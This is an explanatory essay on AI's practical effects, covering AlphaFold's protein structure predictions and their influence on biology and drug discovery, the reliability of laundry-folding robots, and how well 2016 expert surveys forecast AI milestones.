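A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein can do in a cell. The order of the amino acids is cheap to find because it follows directly from DNA. Finding the shape of one protein by experiment costs around $100,000 or more and takes months to years, according to Hill and Stein (2026) in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. By their count, biologists have published about 130,000 different structures since the early 1970s, while the known sequences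 number in the hundreds of millions.

Predicting the shape from the sequence would fill this gap, but a computer can't do it by trying every shape. In 1969 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Many proteins fold in under a second, but trying all those shapes at 10¹³ a second would take 10³⁴ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

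### A blind contest with an exact score

Since 1994, researchers have tested prediction methods every two years in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). Experimenters tell the organisers about structures they have solved, or soon will, but have not published. The organisers release only the sequences. Teams typically have three weeks to predict the shapes, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, most targets are harder than a newly solved protein picked at random.

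The main score, GDT_TS, measures how many amino acids a prediction puts in nearly the right place. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the experimental one and check one carbon atom in each amino acid:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

P₁ is the percentage of these atoms within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction with 50%, 75%, 90% and 97% of its atoms within the four distances scores 78. Assessors have long considered a prediction that scores 90 to be as accurate as an experiment, since experiments have errors too.

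Hill and Stein report that the winning team's average rarely passed 40 until 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) gives AlphaFold 2's median error as 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method's median error was 2.8 ångströms. John Moult, who founded CASP, said the problem was in some sense solved.

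CASP was also a realistic test, because its targets were proteins that biologists were studying anyway. Jumper and colleagues then tested AlphaFold 2 on 3,144 protein chains that were newer than its training data and not closely related to anything in it. The median error was 1.46 ångströms, somewhat worse than in the contest but still very good. Going from CASP targets to these proteins was a much smaller change than Watson's move from quiz clues to cancer patients.

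### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

AlphaFold 2 gets much of its information from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may spoil the fit unless the other changes as well. When biologists compare the same protein in many species, such pairs tend to change together, even if they are far apart in the chain. *Starting at Go* recounts that researchers had turned to this kind of evidence by around 2010, as it became clear that simulating the physics would not be accurate enough. AlphaFold 2 used the evidence far more efficiently than earlier programs:

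1. It searches databases for related sequences and lines them up, so that each column shows the same position in different proteins.
2. A series of 48 network blocks updates two tables, one for the aligned sequences and one with an entry for every pair of amino acids. The blocks use *attention*, a technique also central to language models, which gives more weight to whichever parts of the input matter most for the entry being updated. They also work on three amino acids at a time, because if A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be far from C.
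3. A structure module starts with every amino acid at the same point, then moves and turns each one to fit the tables. It lets the chain come apart while it does this, so it can correct one part without disturbing the rest.
4. The program feeds the result back through the network several times, and gives each amino acid a confidence score.

DeepMind first trained AlphaFold 2's network on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental structures. It then used that network to predict structures for about 350,000 more proteins, and trained a new network on a mixture of experimental structures and the most confident predictions. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which needed no human examples, AlphaFold 2 could not have started without the experimental structures.

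A biologist can use the confidence scores to judge which parts of a prediction to trust. The scores are fairly reliable, but Hill and Stein cite a comparison with about 100 experimental structures in which roughly 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of position.

### What AlphaFold 2 left unsolved

Jumper and colleagues claimed to have addressed only the "structure prediction component" of the protein folding problem. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but not the steps by which the chain reaches it, so it doesn't explain how proteins fold so quickly. It usually gives one shape, although many proteins change shape as they work. It also predicts the effects of mutations poorly. Changing one amino acid hardly alters the set of related sequences it relies on, so it tends to predict nearly the same shape even if the real protein would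 no longer hold that shape.

In *Nature* in 2024, DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs introduced AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. CASP16, held that year, included most of these problems. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results, and *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* gives more detail on complexes, in which several proteins join together.

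| Problem | Best results at CASP in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | About as close to experiment as experimental error allows |
| Complexes of several proteins | Leading teams predicted slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy |
| Antibodies bound to their targets | Much improved, but still poor on three of eight targets |
| Proteins with drug-like molecules | Good on fairly easy targets, though often short of experimental accuracy |
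| RNA | Poor unless a related structure is known |
| Several shapes of the same molecule | Mostly poor unless a related structure is known |

AlphaFold 3 was only modestly better than AlphaFold 2 on proteins, but it beat every team that entered the drug-like molecule category. The organisers saw a plateau in these results, so CASP (2026) focused the 2026 contest on weak areas, including antibodies, drug-like molecules, RNA and proteins with few known relatives. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and picks the best candidate. We can't conclude from these rankings that the plateau has ended, because they don't measure how close the winning predictions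 came to the experimental structures.

The largest reported advance since AlphaFold 3 came in February 2026, when Isomorphic Labs announced that its drug design engine had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test with proteins and drug-like molecules. The engine also estimates how tightly a molecule binds, which a structure alone does not show. It is proprietary, so it won't spread through biology as AlphaFold 2 did.

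### Effects on biology

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code in July 2021, along with a free database of 365,000 predicted structures. A year later the database covered over 200 million proteins, though it excluded viral proteins for safety reasons. Google DeepMind (2025) counts more than 200,000 papers that used elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, unusually soon after the discovery. The prize shows how highly other scientists rated AlphaFold, but measuring its effect on the field requires a comparison.

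Hill and Stein compared research on two groups of proteins, 546,646 in all, leaving out papers that reported structures. The first group already had experimental structures when the database opened, so the predictions added little about them, while the second group had none. For example, if papers on the first group grew by 10% and papers on the second by 32%, the second group's relative gain would be 20% (1.32 ÷ 1.10 = 1.20).

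The real gain in papers about proteins without an experimental structure was 16% to 25%, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers about several proteins, and 35% to 40% by 2024. Proteins with and without experimental structures had followed similar trends before 2021, and papers about proteins with newly predicted structures were more likely to cite AlphaFold, so the predictions probably caused much of the change. The gain started from a low base, since proteins with experimental structures had each been the subject of at least nine times as many papers.

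In one of these projects, the biochemist Andrea Pauli wanted to know how a protein on zebrafish eggs recognises sperm. AlphaFold provided the structure of Tmem81, a protein whose role in reproduction nobody knew. Her team used it to propose that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together to recognise the egg, and then confirmed this in the laboratory.

More surprisingly, Hill and Stein found that researchers who solve protein structures by experiment kept publishing them at almost the same rate after AlphaFold's release as before. By early 2024, more than 60% of new structures came from data collected after the release, so these researchers were not just finishing old projects.

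Many experimenters used AlphaFold's predictions in their own work. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method for determining protein structures, researchers scatter X-rays off a protein crystal and work out which shape produced the pattern. This is much easier if they can start from a similar known structure. Before AlphaFold, researchers used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no similar known structure than for other proteins. Afterward, the gap fell below 10 points because researchers could start from a predicted structure instead.

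*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) compared researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 with similar structural biologists who did not. The AlphaFold users submitted experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher, but published only 2.5% more papers. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab carried it out and kept control of the methods.

The increase of nearly half seems hard to reconcile with Hill and Stein's flat total. If AlphaFold users were a small share of the field, even a large gain among them might barely change the total. But some of the difference between users and non-users probably existed before AlphaFold. Hill and Stein cite evidence that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say that their matching could not rule out such differences. This problem affects Hill and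 Stein's design less because it compares proteins, and nobody chose which proteins to predict based on how productive their researchers were.

"AI as Normal Technology" argued that producing new findings is not the bottleneck in science. Protein folding is a partial counterexample, for basic research but not for medicine. A large supply of new structures led biologists to study proteins they had neglected, so the lack of structures had been holding back some basic research.

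### From a structure to a medicine

Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein and change what it does. Researchers must first show that the protein matters in a disease. They then look for molecules that bind to it, improve the best ones, test them in animals and run trials in people. Knowing the protein's structure helps mainly with finding and improving the molecule. The drug saquinavir, for example, blocks an enzyme that HIV needs in order to multiply. Biologists solved the enzyme's structure in 1989, chemists designed molecules to fit it, and American regulators approved saquinavir in 1995. This was much faster than the 10 to 15 years that drug development usually takes, because regulators had sped up their reviews during the AIDS epidemic.

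Suppose solving the structure takes one year of a 12-year project. Getting it instantly would shorten the project by about 8%, and by less if the team could have done other work while waiting. If the protein's structure was already known, AlphaFold would save no time. AlphaFold could matter more by opening new drug targets. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that as many as 4,500 human proteins could be drug targets and that approved drugs act on only about 15% of them.

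Published research shows no sign of this so far. Hill and Stein looked for an increase in experiments that test small molecules against the newly predicted proteins and found none through 2024. Their estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many such experiments secret. Hill and Stein's explanation is that a structure isn't enough to start a drug project when nobody knows what the protein does in a disease. The recent growth in basic research may eventually supply that knowledge.

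Human trials are a still larger obstacle. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives rough figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for the share of drugs that pass each stage:

| Stage | Main question | Usual length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
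| Phase 3 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Multiplying these gives 6% to 7%, so about one drug in 15 that enters trials gets through all three phases. More drugs fail in Phase 2 than at any other stage. A molecule can fit its protein perfectly and still fail at this stage, because the protein may matter less to the disease than researchers thought. Predicting the structure more accurately would not reveal that mistake.

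By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest to approval was zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment that the agency expects to rule on in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI-discovered drug is disputed, because Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. Among earlier candidates, one was dropped by its company in Phase 1 and another failed in Phase 2.

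Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded to build on AlphaFold, has not reached this stage. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced in November that it had raised $5 billion and had good results from work before human trials. According to AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026), the company had hoped to begin its first trials by the end of 2025 and now aims for the end of 2026.

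The lack of an approved drug based on AlphaFold's predictions is very weak evidence against its usefulness for medicine. A drug project that began with a predicted structure in 2021 would normally finish between 2031 and 2036, so there would probably be no approved drug by now even if the predictions were very useful.

### Large effects without broad ability

AlphaFold 2 does one job, which is predicting protein structures. It can't read a paper, plan an experiment or say why a protein is worth studying, so biologists supply everything else. It still changed how experimenters work and which proteins biologists investigate. A narrow system can therefore transform work in a scientific field, and anyone who watched only for general ability would have missed one of AI's largest effects on science.

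It is less clear whether AlphaFold foretold similar advances across science, because protein folding was an unusually favourable problem. Biologists had spent decades working out protein structures, and since the 1990s researchers have had to deposit a structure in the public archive to publish a paper on it. Jumper and colleagues put the number of different proteins with known structures at around 100,000. At $100,000 each, repeating those experiments would cost about $10 billion. The field also had an exact way to score predictions and a blind contest to show which methods worked. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson similarly conclude that AI can help a field get past a bottleneck that is clearly defined and for which data already exist.

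The results for RNA suggest how much the data mattered. RNA is also a chain that folds, the same laboratories work on it, and CASP scores the predictions in much the same way, but neural networks did no better on it than older methods in 2024. RNA may be harder for other reasons too, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that the archive contains far fewer RNA structures. Predicting how an antibody fits its target is difficult for a related reason. The two did not evolve together over millions of years, so their sequences contain little evidence of how they fit.

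The first systematic test suggests that general-purpose models also need such favourable conditions. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) asked AI coding agents to predict protein structures within fixed time limits. The agents did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, and much worse without it. They were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts, whereas AlphaFold 2 provides a useful measure of its own reliability.

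AlphaFold is therefore a good precedent for problems such as weather forecasting, where there are decades of measurements and forecasts can be checked against the next day's weather. It is a much weaker precedent for finding out which proteins cause a disease. Nobody has an archive of 100,000 right answers to that question, and checking a single new answer can take years of experiments and a clinical trial.

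## Laundry folding and the gap between demonstration and dependable skill

In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley folded 50 towels in 50 attempts, but companies only began putting laundry robots in customers' homes 16 years later. Laundry is therefore a good test of the dependability assumption, which is that a system can repeat its success at a useful speed and cost. A robot that can fold one item well enough for a video may need to do so thirty times in a row to finish a family's full basket.

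### Why cloth is hard

Six numbers describe the position of a rigid object such as a mug, three for where it is and three for how it is turned. A towel can bend anywhere, so even roughly tracking its shape with a ten-by-ten grid of points takes 300 numbers. Cloth also hides parts of itself. One sleeve of a crumpled shirt may lie under the other, and a robot has to lift or shake the shirt to find it, which changes the shirt's shape again.

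Folding also depends on touch. *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*, from the humanoid robot company Figure, explains that a towel has no single correct place to grasp and that a slight slip of a finger can make it bunch up or fall. A person feels the slip and adjusts their grip without thinking, but many robots have simple two-fingered grippers and have to detect the slip with a camera.

Computers mastered chess decades before laundry, as Moravec's paradox would suggest. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec proposed that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to make animals extremely good at seeing and moving, so people don't notice how much work their brains are doing. Abstract reasoning is very recent. It feels difficult because we are not well adapted to it, but it may need much less computation than picking up a sock.

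Critics of the paradox object that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. People quote the cases that fit, such as chess and walking, and ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. The evolutionary explanation also doesn't easily account for differences between physical skills. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) reports that a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record, when no robot could reliably do the whole laundry process. Running evolved at least as early as handling objects. But a running track is more predictable than a pile of clothes, which seems to explain the difference better than evolution does.

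Another possible explanation is a lack of data. Language models learned from an enormous amount of existing writing, but there was no similar record of what hands do. If this is the main reason, robots' physical skills should improve quickly once companies collect enough recordings.

### From 25 minutes a towel to two minutes a shirt

The Berkeley robot picked up a towel, turned it in front of its cameras until it found the corners, grasped two of them and followed a programmed sequence of folds. It averaged just under 25 minutes per towel. Its perfect score over 50 attempts is limited evidence of reliability, because a robot that succeeds 94% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of achieving the same score.

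Two companies then tried to sell folding machines. The Japanese company Seven Dreamers developed Laundroid, a large cabinet that was supposed to sort and fold a load of clothes. Its planned price was about $16,000. It took several minutes per garment, and the company went bankrupt in 2019. FoldiMate's machine was to cost about $1,000, but its owner had to clip on each garment by hand. A person therefore still had to find the right places to hold a crumpled shirt, which is the hardest step for a machine. FoldiMate also closed without bringing its machine to market.

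Michigan Public (2022) describes SpeedFolding, a later robot from a team that included Berkeley researchers. Its neural network learned from 4,300 actions by people and machines how to fling, drag and smooth a garment before folding it. With two fixed arms and an overhead camera, the robot took less than two minutes per garment and succeeded 93% of the time. It was still much slower than a shop employee. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected robots to match an employee's speed and quality by about then.

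The robots of 2024 and 2025 use *vision-language-action models*. These take camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a written or spoken instruction, and produce the next short series of movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. Physical Intelligence's model π0 folded laundry in 2024. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, gives the company's later success rates as 95% on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Figure's humanoid folded towels in 2025, but the company published no success rate with its announcement.

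### What the 2026 figures measure

By late 2026 several companies had reported success rates of about 99%, but the tests differed in what they counted as a success.

| Robot | Work | Result | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gobano | White towels in an industrial laundry, 18 hours | 99.5% | Successful folds |
| Dyna | Over 850 napkins in 24 hours | 99.4% | Successful folds |
| Sunday's Memo, July test | 785 garments in unfamiliar homes | 99.1% | Garments folded and stacked |
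| Figure's Helix 2.5 | 420 trials in 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% | Whole chores finished |

In *Robots are finally folding towels*, DeGeurin (2026) reports that a robot from the French startup Gobano Robotics spent an 18-hour shift taking white towels from a heap and folding them at 68% of a human worker's throughput. It therefore did about as much as a person would in 12 hours. Gobano stresses that the robot can notice and correct a mistake without help. A towel that takes three tries still counts as a success, so retries reduce the throughput but not the success rate. Neither measure covers the robot's cost or its ability to handle anything except towels.

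Dyna Robotics has the longest commercial record. Rivière and Denain say its robots folded over 200,000 towels for 10 clients in three months, and that 99% passed the quality check. About 2,000 towels were therefore rejected, but a laundry can put those back in the pile. Dyna's napkin test shows why "percent of human speed" figures need careful reading. Folding 850 napkins in 24 hours takes 102 seconds each, which Dyna called about 60% of human speed. At that ratio, a person would need about a minute per napkin, which seems slow unless the fold was elaborate.

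Household clothes are more varied. In *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), the company Sunday tested its wheeled, two-armed robot Memo on nine types of garment in homes it had not used for training. Memo folded and stacked 778 of 785 garments (99.1%), taking a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds each. It succeeded with all 98 pairs of shorts and 18 of 19 blouses. Human graders, using rules fixed in advance, gave 98% of the finished folds at least four stars out of five. Sunday left out socks, bras and underwear because people usually pair, sort or hang them, so the results don't cover everything in a normal basket of laundry.

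Memo was no faster than SpeedFolding had been in 2022, but it could work in more places. SpeedFolding worked at a fixed station, whereas Memo had to handle unfamiliar bedrooms, different lighting and clothes on the floor.

Sunday gives a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points, which is the result of treating all 785 attempts as independent. But attempts in the same home share the same light, bed and owner's taste in clothes, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry “solved”* (2026) praises the company for disclosing so much but calls the result "self-graded homework", because Sunday chose the homes and the task and measured the results itself.

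In autumn 2026, Sunday began a trial in which its robot Memo folds and sorts laundry in families' homes. Sunday says it trains Memo to move at half a person's natural pace for most tasks, because this feels safer and makes the robot's precision easier to check.

Figure reported a much lower success rate, 56%, but on a stricter test. In September 2026 the company tested its Helix 2.5 model on folding towels, making beds and tidying toys in 30 rented homes. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports 237 successes in 420 trials. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from Tencent's technology news service 腾讯科技, explains that Figure gave no credit for partial success and counted any safety intervention by a person as a failure. To pass the tidying test, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys.

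Hart (2026) reports in *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* that the robot succeeded at 67% of beds but only 40% of toy-tidying trials. If each trial involved 14 toys and each toy was an independent chance to fail, a 40% success rate would mean about 94% per toy. The result would have looked much better if it had been counted per toy, as Sunday counts garments.

### From one garment to a basket

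The same arithmetic applies to laundry. If a robot succeeds on each item with probability *p*, and the items are independent, then

chance of finishing *n* items without error = *p*ⁿ

For a basket of 30 items, this gives:

| Success per item | Average failures per basket | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3 | 4% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.5% | 0.15 | 86% |

A demonstration with one shirt can't easily distinguish these robots, because the 90% robot succeeds nine times out of ten and the 99.5% robot almost every time. Over a whole basket, the 90% robot almost always misfolds at least one item, while the 99.5% robot usually makes no mistakes. Rivière and Denain suggest that a robot that did laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at about $20,000. If customers expect 90% of baskets to be free of errors, the robot needs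 to succeed on about 99.65% of items.

Real failures are correlated. A robot that can't handle one slippery blouse will probably fail on it every week and do well on everything else. At the same average success rate, correlated failures give more perfect baskets and a few very bad ones. An owner might prefer that, since they can learn to keep the blouse out of the basket.

Recovering from mistakes can help more than avoiding them. Suppose a robot folds 90% of items correctly at the first attempt, notices nine out of ten of its failures, and gets one more try at each of those with the same 90% chance of success. Its success rate per item becomes

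0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 98.1%

Retrying raises the chance of an error-free basket from 4% to 56%, while the robot makes only 9% more attempts. Companies clearly rely on retrying. heise online describes a Dyna robot that often needs up to five tries to catch a corner of the cloth but then folds it into a perfect rectangle. Retrying works only if the robot notices the mistake and the mistake can be undone, as mistakes in folding laundry usually can.

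How much a failure matters also depends on what the robot does next. If it leaves a badly folded shirt on the pile and carries on, its owner can fold the shirt in half a minute, but if it stops and waits for help, the rest of the basket stays unfolded until someone comes. At a 99.5% success rate per item, a robot that stops at every failure would need help about once every seven baskets. That is tolerable when the owner is at home, but it makes the robot much less useful if they bought it to work while they were out.

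### Speed and price

Slowness matters less at home than in an industrial laundry. At Memo's median time, 30 garments take about 66 minutes, which is fine if nobody needs the clothes before evening. In an industrial laundry, the robot competes with machines as well as workers. IFR's *Intelligent robots for commercial laundries* (2023) describes a system from the Munich startup Sewts that feeds 500 to 600 textiles an hour into existing folding machines. Large laundries had already automated folding but still needed people to pick up the crumpled cloth.

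Household robots are expensive for what they do. Weave Robotics' Isaac 1, which sorts laundry, makes beds and tidies rooms, costs $7,999 or $449 a month (PYMNTS, *Weave's $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry*, 2026). 1X's humanoid Neo costs $20,000 or $499 a month, and DeGeurin notes that a person wearing a headset may be controlling it while it does chores. Memo is not on general sale, and humanoid.guide puts the cost of each hand-built unit at about $20,000.

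Someone who folds a garment in half a minute spends 15 minutes a week folding 30 garments, or about an hour a month. A household that rented Isaac 1 only for folding would pay $449 to avoid that hour of work. Large families would get more for their money, but for most people the price makes sense only if the robot is also good at other chores.

### What folding predicts about other work

One reason to expect folding skill to carry over to other tasks is that companies no longer build folding robots the way Berkeley did in 2010. Figure used the same model design and training settings for towels as for sorting parcels, and changed only the data. Physical Intelligence went further with π0.7, a single model released in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues report in *π0.7* that it matched or nearly matched versions specially trained for folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes.

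The researchers trained π0.7 on bad examples as well as good ones. They labeled each recording for speed, quality and mistakes so that the model could learn from clumsy attempts without copying them. When the model is in use, operators ask it for fast, high-quality performance. With the labels, the model kept getting better at folding as the researchers added recordings of mixed quality, but without them, adding more recordings could make it worse.

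The team also had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms that had supplied no laundry data. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators who controlled the arms remotely and were also using them to fold shirts for the first time. The model had learned something about folding that did not depend on one robot's body. The operators' result also bears on Moravec's paradox, because people with all the advantages that evolution gives a human brain still failed on about one shirt in five. Some of the difficulty must therefore come from the robot's arms, grippers and cameras.

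Sunday's experiments support the idea that a lack of data was a large part of the problem. The company trained versions of its model on different amounts of recordings of people doing many kinds of tasks, then gave each version the same final training on folding. The version trained without the recordings succeeded 96% of the time in familiar conditions and 14% in unfamiliar ones. The version trained on all of them succeeded in all 50 trials in both. In Figure's test, similar training on human behaviour raised the success rate in unfamiliar homes from 9% to 56%.

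A counterargument is that companies chose laundry because it suits their robots. Dropping a shirt does no harm, unlike dropping a glass, which makes a mess and could injure someone. The robot can stand in one place for most of the job and work slowly without ruining anything. It also handles clothes one at a time, so a mistake with one rarely spoils the others. Good results at folding might then reflect the choice of task more than the robot's general skill.

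Sunday's decision to limit the autumn trial to laundry fits this view, since Memo had already cleared tables, loaded dishwashers and made espresso in demonstrations. The company says it has not yet tested vacuuming, tidying toys or making coffee to the same standard. Rivière and Denain found a similar pattern when they rated six household tasks in February 2026. Laundry and tidying a bedroom were the closest to real use. Robots could do only parts of cleaning a kitchen or taking out the trash, watered plants badly, and had barely started on cooking a simple meal, where mistakes are harder to undo.

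Scores are also lower on broader tests. Ai2, a research institute, reports that its MolmoAct 2 model averaged 20.6% on a set of simulated household tasks and Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 averaged 10.3%, both far below 99%. These numbers probably understate what the best robots can do, because Ai2 deliberately made the test difficult and π0.7 is a newer model.

The two cases are compatible because there is strong evidence that the training method carries over to other tasks, but much less that reliability comes with it. Ai and colleagues say π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it has trained on, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. That is impressive for a machine doing something for the first time, but a robot with an 80% chance of putting away each dish correctly would put away 30 without a mistake only about once in 800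 attempts.

We can learn little from folding about the paid physical jobs that robots already do. Warehouse robots were picking up varied items with over 99% reliability before any robot could fold a family's laundry, because warehouse operators can arrange shelves and containers around the machine. Folding is more informative about jobs where a robot stands in one place and handles soft, unbreakable items. Dyna is trying to go beyond these jobs with Taku. ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) reports the company's claim that Taku can load washers, chop vegetables and stock shelves. Building work and furniture assembly are much further away because they require tools, precise contact and long series of steps in places that keep changing.

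Household robots don't need general skill to sell well. Hart counts roughly 7,000 humanoids in industrial and professional service use in 2025, compared with tens of millions of robot vacuums shipped. A robot vacuum does one easy job, and a missed patch of floor, like a crooked fold, matters little.

Sunday claims that each chore it masters will make the next one easier. The second chore will be a better test of this than any further improvement in folding. If Memo can go from loading a dishwasher in a video to doing it 99% of the time in unfamiliar homes, with much less new data than laundry needed, laundry was an early sign of a generally useful household robot. If dishes take as much work as laundry did, companies will have to make robots dependable one chore at a time.

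## Expert forecasts of milestones

AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop employee by about 2022. They expected machines to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for university students, around 2050. Moravec's paradox would have suggested the opposite order, and the mathematics did come first. Surveys like this one record how well experts foresaw milestones and how much they changed their minds about AI in general when one was reached.

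### The 2016 survey

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. The survey ran in May and June 2016, soon after AlphaGo's win in Seoul, and covered 32 narrow tasks. Each respondent saw only some of the tasks, so each task's forecast comes from 24 to 52 people.

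Survey respondents estimated when each task would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. They were told to ignore whether any lab would choose to. This keeps a forecast from failing just because nobody was interested in the task, but it makes the forecast hard to check, since outsiders can't see what labs could have done but didn't.

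On average, respondents gave 20 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. They also gave an even chance of reaching "high-level machine intelligence" by 2061, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

### Scoring the forecasts

Levermore (2023) checked the 32 tasks in February 2023. He judged that labs had publicly achieved 10 of them, and estimated that the experts had expected about 9 by then. He also calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts:

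Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a 90% chance to something that happened scores 0.01, and one who gave it 10% scores 0.81. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

The experts scored 0.21, where lower is better. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner, so they had the overall pace about right. To test whether they also knew which tasks would come first, Levermore shuffled the forecasts randomly among the tasks, and the score worsened to 0.31.

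That last comparison overstates the experts' skill. Levermore shuffled only once, and the average over all possible shuffles of his numbers is about 0.27. A forecaster who gave every task the same 28% chance (9 in 32) would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the experts. But Levermore rounded most of the experts' probabilities down, which probably made their score worse. The experts were good at predicting how many tasks AI would achieve, but there is only weak evidence that they could predict which ones.

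AI had not achieved four of the eight tasks that the experts had given at least an even chance: folding laundry, winning at StarCraft 2, winning at Angry Birds, and learning Atari games in 20 minutes of play. It had achieved six tasks that they had given only about a 10% chance. Four of the six involve writing text or code, such as answering open-ended questions and programming simple algorithms in Python. Levermore concludes that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. Large language models were probably behind most of the surprises, so the experts' errors may stem from one big mistake.

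### Ten years on

Many of the 2016 forecasts have now fallen due. The dates below are the years by which respondents gave each task an even chance.

| Task | Forecast | Outcome | AI compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2019 | Not by February 2023 (Levermore) | Slower |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Still too slow in 2026 | Slower |
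| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players, seeing only the screen | 2022 | Not by February 2023 (Levermore) | Slower |
| Write simple algorithms in good Python | 2024 | Done by February 2023 (Levermore) | Faster |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | Done by February 2023 (Levermore) | Faster |
| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | Almost certainly feasible by 2026 | About as expected, or faster |
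| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | Almost certainly feasible by 2026 | Decades faster |
| Routinely find and prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2059 | Proving them, yes; choosing them, less clear | Probably decades faster |

Robots can now fold most clothes, but even Gobano's towel-folding robot was slower than a human worker.

The two game forecasts had already failed by the time Levermore checked them. Labs may have lost interest in the games once language models became more promising, so the failures don't prove that the games were too hard. Under the survey's definition, a task counts as feasible if a lab could do it, even if the lab ignores it.

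Levermore did not count the essay as done in 2023. Language models have since passed professional exams, so they should easily earn high marks in a school history class. But the survey also required the essay to pass plagiarism detectors. In 2016 these detectors looked for copied text, while a teacher today might also want to catch text written by AI. Zhao and colleagues showed that software can often detect such text, so a strict judge might still fail the essay on this point.

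The mathematical forecasts were the furthest off. In September 2026, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A company that can do this could almost certainly match the best Putnam entrants within a year if it tried. The theorem task is less clear-cut because the machine must also come up with the theorems, whereas people had posed the Navier–Stokes problem long before.

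### How the long-range forecasts moved

For years, researchers' long-range forecasts hardly moved after big successes in AI, which suggests that they did not treat single milestones as strong evidence about AI in general. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 that repeated most of the questions from a 2016 survey. Between 2016 and 2022, a period that included AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060.

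In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) analysed forecasts from a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, whose median date was also 2060. They also resurveyed respondents from 2016 and could match 49 people's answers across the two surveys. This group's date moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was too small to rule out chance.

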